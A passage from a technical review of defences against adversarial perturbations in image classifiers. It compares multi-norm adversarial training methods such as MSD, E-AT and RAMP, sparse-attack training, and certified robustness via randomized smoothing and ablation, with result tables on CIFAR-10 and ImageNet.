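| avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
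| max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, the highest possible union accuracy here is 66.2%, and the max network is five points below that. The max network's union accuracy is only 1.4 points below its ℓ1 accuracy, so it classifies most images correctly under both attacks or under neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm.

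### Multi steepest descent

The max strategy runs each attack separately, so an ℓ1 attack can't build on progress that an ℓ∞ attack has made. Maini and colleagues combined them in multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses between the norms at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ.
2. For each norm p, take that norm's steepest step vₚ and project the result onto that norm's ball, which gives δₚ = Πₚ(δ + vₚ).
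3. Run the network on all the candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat from the new perturbation.

Training then minimises the loss on the final perturbation, which approximates the worst case over all the balls. With three norms, each step needs three forward passes to compare the candidates but only one gradient computation. Croce and Hein measured about twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training for the same number of steps. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps, which made their training much slower.

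On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy with 98.3% clean accuracy. Maini and colleagues' own versions of max and avg reached 42.1% and 34.9%. But Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% and 49.9% for these strategies at the same budgets, so the improvement over the best earlier result is 6 points, not 16. (The two groups tested with different sets of attacks, which makes even this comparison approximate.)

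MSD's larger benefit on MNIST may be reliability. Maini and colleagues tried many training settings for each method. MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of its runs, while the max strategy exceeded 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of its runs. MSD networks also had fewer threshold filters, which fits with their greater resistance to gradient-free attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and the usual ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, MSD had 81.1% clean accuracy and 47.0% union accuracy. Union accuracy was 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. A later comparison did not reproduce MSD's lead over max.

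### Quick fine-tuning with the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein reduced the cost in two ways. Their convex-hull result for linear classifiers suggests that robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks brings ℓ2 robustness with it, so they left out the ℓ2 attack. They also ran only one attack per batch. This is extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), and its loss on each batch is the ordinary adversarial loss for the chosen norm. It chooses ℓ1 or ℓ∞ at random, with probability

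$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1+\mathrm{err}_\infty},$$

where errₚ is the network's recent error rate on training batches attacked in norm p. If the network currently misclassifies 90% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, the next batch is an ℓ1 batch with probability 0.9/1.4, or 64%.

The table compares E-AT with the other methods, using the same ResNet-18, data and budgets as the single-norm comparison. "Random norm", a method by Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms for each batch. Croce and Hein measured the times during fine-tuning, where an epoch (one pass through the training images) of ordinary ℓ∞ training took 151 seconds.

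| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

MSD's 12-point lead over max has disappeared. Weak training attacks probably hurt the max strategy more, because it depends on each attack being effective on its own. With better attacks, the five methods are within four points of each other. The methods that always train on the worst case have the highest union accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy.

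Fine-tuning an existing robust network saves far more computation than choosing a faster loss. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs, which took eight minutes. Its union accuracy rose from 7.7% to 42.2%, almost exactly what E-AT achieves when training from scratch. Clean accuracy fell by one point and ℓ∞ accuracy by four.

The same three epochs raised the union accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, a very large ℓ∞-trained network, from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose by 50 points, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of the XCiT transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, at budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. Its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

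A model can gain some multi-norm robustness without any ℓ1 attack in training. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the input during ordinary ℓ∞ training and learned how strong the noise should be at each coordinate. This increased training time by about 10% and raised the union accuracy of four training methods by 14 to 20 points, from about 15% to 20% initially.

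These starting values are two to three times what Croce and Hein measured for ℓ∞-trained networks at nearly the same budgets, so Patil and colleagues' ℓ1 attacks were probably too weak and their final scores too high. Their networks also use noise when making predictions, which makes them harder to test.

### RAMP

The drop in ℓ∞ accuracy during fine-tuning was the starting point for Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*. They found that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch of E-AT. RAMP tries to prevent this by making the network's predictions under ℓ1 attacks resemble its predictions under ℓ∞ attacks. For each image, it computes both perturbations and minimises

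$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in\gamma}\sum_j p_\infty^{(i)}(j)\,\log\frac{p_\infty^{(i)}(j)}{p_1^{(i)}(j)} .$$

The first term is Tramèr and Boneh's max loss over the two attacks. In the second term, p∞(j) and p1(j) are the probabilities that the network gives to class j on the two attacked versions of an image. The sum over j is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second term covers only the n_c images in the set γ, which the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so the network doesn't learn to copy wrong answers.

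Jiang and Singh choose which two norms to pair by comparing the volumes of the balls. They say that this selects ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, but the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a larger volume than the ℓ1 ball of radius 12, so the rule would select ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Pairing ℓ1 with ℓ∞ is still the sensible choice, because those two norms conflict most in the single-norm experiments.

When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training to recover some clean accuracy. In each epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares their weight changes layer by layer. Where the two changes point in broadly the same direction, RAMP mixes part of the clean change into the update. For a ResNet-18, the extra clean training takes 6 seconds per epoch, compared with 78 seconds for ordinary adversarial training on the same hardware. In total,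 RAMP takes longer than E-AT but less time than max.

From scratch, RAMP gave the ResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 81.2% and a union accuracy of 44.6%. That is 0.6 points above max, about the size of the variation between runs. The results are clearer for fine-tuning larger networks, all of them ℓ∞-trained at the start:

| Network | Extra training data | E-AT clean | E-AT union | RAMP clean | RAMP union |
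|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | No | 85.3% | 41.6% | 84.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | No | 87.8% | 45.1% | 87.1% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | Yes | 89.3% | 47.9% | 89.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | Yes | 89.8% | 50.5% | 89.4% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | Yes | 89.6% | 51.6% | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 58.2% | 17.8% | 55.6% | 20.9% |
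| ImageNet, XCiT-S | No | 68.4% | 23.4% | 66.0% | 29.1% |

RAMP beats E-AT on every network, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the improvement is as small for the largest network as for the ResNet-50, although Jiang and Singh write that it grows with model size.

They also varied the budgets, which exposed a weakness of E-AT. When they raised the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT trained from scratch had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for max and 37.1% for RAMP. The convex-hull rule predicts such a failure because it gives ℓ2 robustness only up to about 0.61 at these ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, so leaving out the ℓ2 attack is safe at 0.5 but not at 1.5. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 at the same budgets, RAMP led max by only 0.3 points, so much of its advantage over E-AT may come from running both attacks on every image.

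Training against several norms also helps against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested matched networks against eight other attacks, including patches, elastic warping and adversarial snow. Union accuracy over all eight was at most 8.6% for the single-norm networks and between 10.9% and 15.9% for the multi-norm ones. Jiang and Singh found the same pattern on a similar set of attacks, where the best single-norm network scored 19.1% and RAMP, a multi-norm method, scored 26.1%.

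### Adversarial training against sparse attacks

None of these methods trains on ℓ0 attacks. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) does, running sparse-PGD for 20 steps per image during training. Its sAT method minimises the ordinary loss on the perturbed images. Its sTRADES method uses the TRADES loss, which is the sum of the loss on the clean image and a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images.

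On CIFAR-10, sAT had 84.5% clean accuracy and 36.2% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) at 20 pixels. sTRADES had 89.8% clean and 61.7% robust accuracy, though later attacks lowered its robust accuracy considerably. An ordinary network had 93.9% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. On a hundred ImageNet classes, sAT had 61.2% robust accuracy at 200 pixels, and its clean accuracy of 86.2% was higher than the ordinary network's 83.0%.

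Two training choices made a large difference to the result. Training with the test budget of 20 pixels gave sTRADES a robust accuracy of only 34.0%, while six times that budget gave 61.7% and ten times gave 55.5%. The choice of attack variant mattered just as much:

| Sparse-PGD variant used in training | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| Unprojected only | 39.4% |
| Projected only | 41.5% |
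| Alternating every five epochs | 51.5% |
| Chosen at random for each batch | 61.7% |

A network trained on only one variant of an attack apparently learns to resist mainly that variant, much as networks trained on SLIDE learned to resist SLIDE. This robustness also transfers poorly to other norms, since the ℓ0-trained networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* had almost no accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

### Why one-step sparse training collapses

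Using twenty attack steps per image makes training slow. Under ℓ∞, a single step can be enough with some precautions. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that cutting training from 20 steps to one lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. sAT failed because of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the weak attack used in training but not to stronger ones.

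In dense norms, the usual cause is the size of the step. A single large step jumps over adversarial examples that lie closer to the original image, so shrinking the perturbation reveals them. Zhong and colleagues tried the same with a collapsed sAT network, scaling the one-step perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of their size. Accuracy never fell below 69%, although sAA reduced it to zero. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, and no rescaling can correct that. (At full size, the network classified 90.4% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 77.5% of the clean ones.)

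The ℓ0 budget also makes the training loss harder to minimise. Training computes a gradient with respect to the weights at the worst perturbation found so far. After a small change in the weights, the worst perturbation may lie on completely different pixels, and the gradient can jump. Zhong and colleagues show that, for a smooth network, the size of this jump is at most

$$L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta ,$$

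where δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations before and after the change in weights, and the constants L describe how smooth the network is. At the training budget of 120 pixels, two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 distance of up to 26.8. The maximum is about 3.5 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 1 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities, for example a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that image. A trade-off loss mixes in the clean image:

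$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(x+\delta).$$

This multiplies the distance term in the bound by α and reduces the other term from 4L_θ to 2(1 + α)L_θ. Setting α = 0.5 halves the distance term and reduces the other to 3L_θ.

In the experiments, soft labels did most of the work. Adding the trade-off loss alone to one-step sAT gave 2.6% robust accuracy, and adding soft labels alone gave 29.3%. The final method, Fast-LS-ℓ0, combines one-step sTRADES with soft labels and random noise on the training images. The table gives robust accuracy at 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, with the stronger of the two sparse-PGD variants in each row:

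| Training method | Time | Clean | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| The same with soft labels and noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step network in less than a sixth of the time. It also seems to have less gradient masking than the original sTRADES network, since a random search beats sparse-PGD by only 2 points on Fast-LS-ℓ0, compared with 20 on sTRADES. That makes Fast-LS-ℓ0's 63.0% more credible than sTRADES's 61.7%, though the two-patch attack that lowered sTRADES to 46.7% would be a more demanding check. Fast-LS-ℓ0 loses about seven points of clean accuracy.

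### Adding defences as new attacks appear

All the multi-norm methods so far assume that the defender knows every attack in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of attacks one at a time and updates the network with ten epochs of fine-tuning. Its main sequence on CIFAR-10 was ℓ2, StAdv (a spatial attack that warps the picture), ℓ∞ and ReColor (which shifts colours).

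Fine-tuning only on the newest attack made the network forget earlier ones. Training on StAdv lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%, and training on ℓ∞ then lowered StAdv accuracy from 54.5% to 11.2%. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference between the average losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's class scores h(x), apart from a term for sampling error. They therefore add a penalty on that movement:

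$$L + \lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{x'} \|h(x_i')-h(x_i)\|_2 ,$$

where x′ᵢ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of training image xᵢ. With the penalty, the two drops shrank to 69.8% to 62.2% and 61.5% to 47.3%.

Even before any fine-tuning, the penalty raised the union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3% for a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Dai and colleagues tested robustness to StAdv and ReColor with a 20-step attack and nothing comparable to AutoAttack, so gradient masking may explain part of this improvement.

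After all four attacks, the results were as follows. Times include the initial training.

| Method | Clean | Union, four attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| max, from scratch | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| avg, from scratch | 87.8% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| Random attack per batch, from scratch | 86.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Sequential, max loss, no penalty | 83.6% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Sequential, one sampled attack per batch, penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

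Dai and colleagues compare the method in the last row with training from scratch and emphasise the time it saves. But sequential training with the plain max loss took the same time and had slightly higher union accuracy. With the penalty, clean accuracy at the end of the sequence was four points higher. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than the sequential method.

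### Union accuracy in 2026

RAMP's 53.3%, from 2024, appears to be the highest published union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Recent work has mostly used other settings. *S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty based on weight statistics and reports the best union accuracy for a ResNet-18 at two less common sets of budgets, one with ℓ∞ at 2/255 and one with ℓ2 at 1.5.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy under the three norms is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a hundred ImageNet classes, compared with 35.84%. Larger training runs are also becoming feasible. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on ImageNet with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks for 100 epochs, whereas Croce and Hein fine-tuned for one.

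Some scores that look higher don't measure union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 60.68% in its "Union" column for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, but this is the average of the network's AutoAttack scores, 53.29% under ℓ∞ and 68.07% under ℓ2. Its true union accuracy can't exceed the lower score, 53.29%, and including an ℓ1 attack could reduce it further.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Every multi-norm network here is less robust in at least one norm than a network with the same architecture trained for that norm alone. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that this trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but the experiments suggest that much of the shortfall on photographs has more ordinary causes.

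Tramèr and Boneh report that their CIFAR-10 avg and max networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so the multi-norm shortfall appeared only when the networks had to generalise to test images. They suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks.

RAMP's results also suggest that data matters more than network size. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra data reached 52.9%, while the WideResNet-34-20 trained without it reached 46.9%. Moving from the WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16, both trained by Gowal and colleagues with extra data, added only 0.4 points.

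Training can also miss a better classifier that is known to exist. Tramèr and Boneh used the avg strategy to train a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts, and its accuracy averaged 73.0% over the two. Rotating and shifting leave black pixels at a picture's edges, so a program could check for these and pass each picture to the matching specialist. This would average 76.8%, but the network didn't learn to do it.

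The gap between RAMP's union accuracy and the lowest of the three specialists' scores is largest in the strongest network. For the ResNet-18, the lowest specialist score is 48.1%, and RAMP is 3.5 points below it. For the WideResNet-70-16, the specialists reach 65.6% under ℓ∞, 81.7% under ℓ2 and 70.2% under ℓ1, so RAMP's 53.3% is 12 points below the lowest. The trade-off seems to get worse in better networks.

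But the network trained only for ℓ∞ had a full training run, while the multi-norm network was only briefly fine-tuned. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the ℓ2-trained version of this network for ℓ∞ for three epochs, it reached only 58.5% under ℓ∞. Short training could explain about seven points of the 12-point gap. Training a network for multiple norms with the full version of the current leading ℓ∞ recipe, including its 300 million synthetic images, would show how much of the rest of the gap remains.

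## Certified robustness under different norms

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If proofs cover 40% of the test images and attacks break 45%, robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, and the remaining 15% of images are neither certified nor broken. Each proof usually covers the ball of only one norm, so certified accuracy, like accuracy under attack, is specific to that norm.

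### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers that analyse a network's layers have trouble with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by certifying a vote instead of the network itself. Their classifier makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, and runs an ordinary network f on all of them. It returns the most common answer:

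$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

To certify an image, they use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound p on its share of the vote. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a share of 84.1% gives a radius of 0.5, and a share of 97.7% gives 1.0. The chance that sampling error makes the radius too large is at most 0.1% per image.

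The formula comes from the worst effect a perturbation δ could have on the vote. Adding δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all networks with the observed vote share p, the share falls most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Only the length of δ matters, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be certified from the vote shares alone, so the guarantee covers only an ℓ2 ball.

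They trained a 110-layer network on noisy images at four noise levels. The table gives its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Noise σ | Clean | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The zeros come from the sampling, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies only establishes a share of at least about 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracies were 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, and certifying each image took 110 seconds.

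Better statistical methods can recover some of the lost certified radius. When a certificate bounds the runner-up class's share of predictions as well as the top class's, the standard statistical correction allows for every class as a possible runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces confidence intervals that typically need to allow for only three to five classes.

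### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees in other norms

A certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d by the norm inequalities, which is about 2.3/255 for a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The guarantee for sparse changes is weaker still. Turning a black pixel white is a change with ℓ2 norm 1.73. Even a mid-grey pixel, which has the least room to change, can move by 0.5 in each channel, which gives a norm of 0.87. So in every image, a radius of 0.5 is too small to cover all possible changes to even one pixel.

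| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget | Pixels that may change freely in any image | Best certified accuracy, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0 | 43% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 6.9/255 | 0 | 14% |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | 1 | at most 14% |
| 7.75 | 35.6/255 | 20 | 0% |

Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 as changing one pixel by 255 steps or ten pixels by 80. Those figures are correct for single colour channels but not for whole pixels.

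Larger images don't help with the conversion from ℓ2 to other norms. Doubling an image's width and height can double the certified ℓ2 radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the ℓ∞ guarantee is that radius divided by √d, which also doubles, so the guarantee stays the same. The number of pixels that can be changed freely rises fourfold, but so does the total number of pixels, so the share of the image stays the same.

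Converting an ℓ2 radius from smoothing is still a reasonable way to get an ℓ∞ certificate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with showing that this conversion gives state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

Uniform noise works better than Gaussian noise for ℓ1 certification. An ℓ2 certificate covers the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, so the Gaussian networks above certify up to 43% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 69.8% and 59.4% at those radii for Yang and colleagues' uniform noise, and 29.2% at a radius of 3.0, a quarter of the usual ℓ1 budget.

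The new method in the same comparison reaches 76.1% at a radius of 3.0. It replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network near each image. A radius calculated this way is guaranteed only if the calculation accounts for the approximation error, so the 76.1% should not be compared with the sampled certificates until that has been checked.

### Randomized ablation

Adding slight Gaussian noise to every pixel protects poorly against an attacker who replaces a few pixels completely. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the image. Their base network receives only k randomly chosen pixels out of d, and the final classification is a vote over its predictions for many such selections. Three extra channels hold 1 minus each colour value, so a hidden pixel, which is zero in all six channels,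 differs from every real colour.

Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. If a random selection contains none of them, the network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. A class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most the probability that a selection contains at least one changed pixel:

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

If the winning class has at least a share p of the vote, the answer is safe whenever p − Δ is above one half, where Δ is the chance that a selection includes a changed pixel. For CIFAR-10, a selection of k = 75 pixels misses all ρ = 7 changed pixels 58.6% of the time, so Δ is 0.414 and the winning class needs more than 91.4% of the vote.

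The calculation doesn't use the colours of the changed pixels, and a pixel counts as one change whether the attacker alters one channel or all three. But the certificate is useless against dense changes. If an attacker shifts every pixel by one brightness step, every selection contains changed pixels and Δ is 1.

Levine and Feizi report the largest number of changed pixels at which at least half of all test images are certified. They used 10,000 selections per image and allowed a 5% chance of error:

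| Dataset | Pixels shown | Clean accuracy | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |

The CIFAR-10 base network classifies 74% of test images correctly from 7% of their pixels. An earlier smoothing method by Lee and colleagues gave pixels random values instead of marking them as hidden. Its median certified radius was 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where the radius counted individual color channels instead of whole pixels.

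The formula also limits how large a certificate can be, however good the network is. With 75 pixels shown, Δ exceeds one half at ten changed pixels, so no CIFAR-10 image can have a certificate above nine. The limit for the ImageNet classifier is 34, and the median certificate among the images it classifies correctly is 33, so the size of these certificates mostly reflects the choice of k. Showing fewer pixels would raise the limit but lower accuracy.

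### Later ℓ0 certificates

In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived a tighter bound for ablation and extended it to predictions that list the k most likely classes. On ImageNet, their classifier has a certified top-3 accuracy of 69.2% when an attacker may change any five pixels. Getting the right class into the top three is easier than ranking it first, so this figure is not comparable with the certificates above.

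*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) certifies robustness without random selections. It divides the input features into separate groups and trains one small model on each, so a changed feature can affect only one vote. If 60 of 100 models choose one class and 25 choose the runner-up, each changed feature can narrow the lead of 35 by at most two, so 17 changes can't overturn it. This certificate involves no sampling error, but each model uses only a small part of the input.

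*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines the two kinds of smoothing by adding noise only to randomly selected parts of the input. It suits defense against an attacker who can change only some pixels, and only by a limited amount. Pure ablation gives overly pessimistic guarantees in this case.

Many of these papers compare methods by their median certificate. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that the median reflects only a small part of the curve of certified accuracy against budget.

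Exact verification, which can determine whether a network is robust on any given image if it has enough time, has also improved for small networks. Most verifiers need a convex set, and the ℓ0 ball is not convex, so they must enclose it in a larger shape. A box around the ball allows changes to every pixel, which usually makes the proof fail. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that the ball's convex hull is the intersection of the box of valid pixel values and an ℓ1-like shape.

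The hull gives much tighter bounds. Suppose that five pixels can raise a linear function by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change two. The box gives a bound of 1.3, the sum of all five. The ℓ1-like shape gives 1.0, twice the largest. The hull gives the exact answer, 0.8, the sum of the two largest. The ℓ1-like shape and the hull have almost the same volume in high dimensions, so volume is again a poor guide to how tight the bounds are. With the tighter bounds, an existing exact verifier ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests.

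### MMR-Universal

Certificates for several norms at once need a network that is easy to verify in all of them. Croce and Hein built their training method, MMR-Universal, on the convex-hull theorem. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss for each image:

$$\sum_{p\in\{1,\infty\}}\lambda_p\left[\frac{1}{k_B}\sum_{i=1}^{k_B}\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d^{B}_{p,i}}{\gamma_p}\Big)+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s\neq y}\max\Big(0,1-\frac{d^{D}_{p,s}}{\gamma_p}\Big)\right].$$

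The first sum covers the ℓp distances to the k_B nearest borders of the linear region, and the second covers the distances to the decision boundaries with the other K − 1 classes. Each term is zero once its distance exceeds γₚ. The weights λₚ balance the two norms.

Croce and Hein trained small convolutional networks and tested them with attacks and verifiers, at budgets of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞. Each pair in the table gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under attack, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. "Provable" training is Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss.

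| Training | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 72.9% | 0–60.4% | 0.8–66.7% | 11.5–47.5% | 0–47.5% |
| Adversarial, all three norms | 64.6% | 0–52.3% | 11.8–58.3% | 23.2–43.0% | 0–42.9% |
| Provable, ℓ∞ | 61.1% | 0–48.1% | 33.9–60.1% | 52.0–53.4% | 0–48.1% |
| Provable, ℓ2 | 59.8% | 0–52.7% | 50.7–55.4% | 45.3–46.4% | 0–46.0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.6–43.6% | 46.4–48.1% | 36.2–36.2% | 35.4–36.2% |

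MMR-Universal is the only one of the networks compared with a certified union accuracy above zero. Its true union accuracy lies in a range less than one percentage point wide, while that of the network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness could be anywhere from 0% to 48.1%. The ℓ∞ network may well be the more robust of the two, but these verifiers cannot prove it.

On German traffic signs, MMR-Universal has a clearer advantage. Its certified union accuracy of 47.6% is higher than the attacked union accuracy of every other network except the one adversarially trained for all three norms. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is much lower than the 76.7% of an ordinary network of the same size, even though the perturbation budgets are between a quarter and a sixth of the usual ones. Larger networks brought no significant improvement.

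### Multi-norm certified training

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained a seven-layer network at the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Their framework, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input coordinate and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. An image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

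The ranges soon become too wide to be useful, so CURE first looks for an adversarial example and then propagates a small box around it. Training this way doesn't guarantee robustness, and a separate verifier has to produce the certificates afterwards. CURE combines ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training much as RAMP combines two attacks. It can take the larger of the two losses, and it can also align the score bounds under the two norms on images already certified in one of them. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ1 budget of 1.0:

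| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Larger of the two losses | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE fine-tuned from ℓ∞ | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Fine-tuning raises certified union accuracy from 3.5% to 29.3% but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 6. Certified robustness therefore depends on the training norms, much as robustness measured by attacks does. CURE also reaches up to 16.0% certified accuracy against 2-by-2-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, where both single-norm networks have 0%.

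The results for the ℓ2-only network need an independent check. Its training uses a box only about a hundred-thousandth the size of the budget, so it is nearly the same as adversarial training. Croce and Hein could certify only 0.1% of images on their ℓ2 adversarially trained network at a fifth of the ℓ2 budget. Jiang and colleagues used a different network and a stronger verifier, but their certified result of 56.5% is still surprisingly high.

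### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

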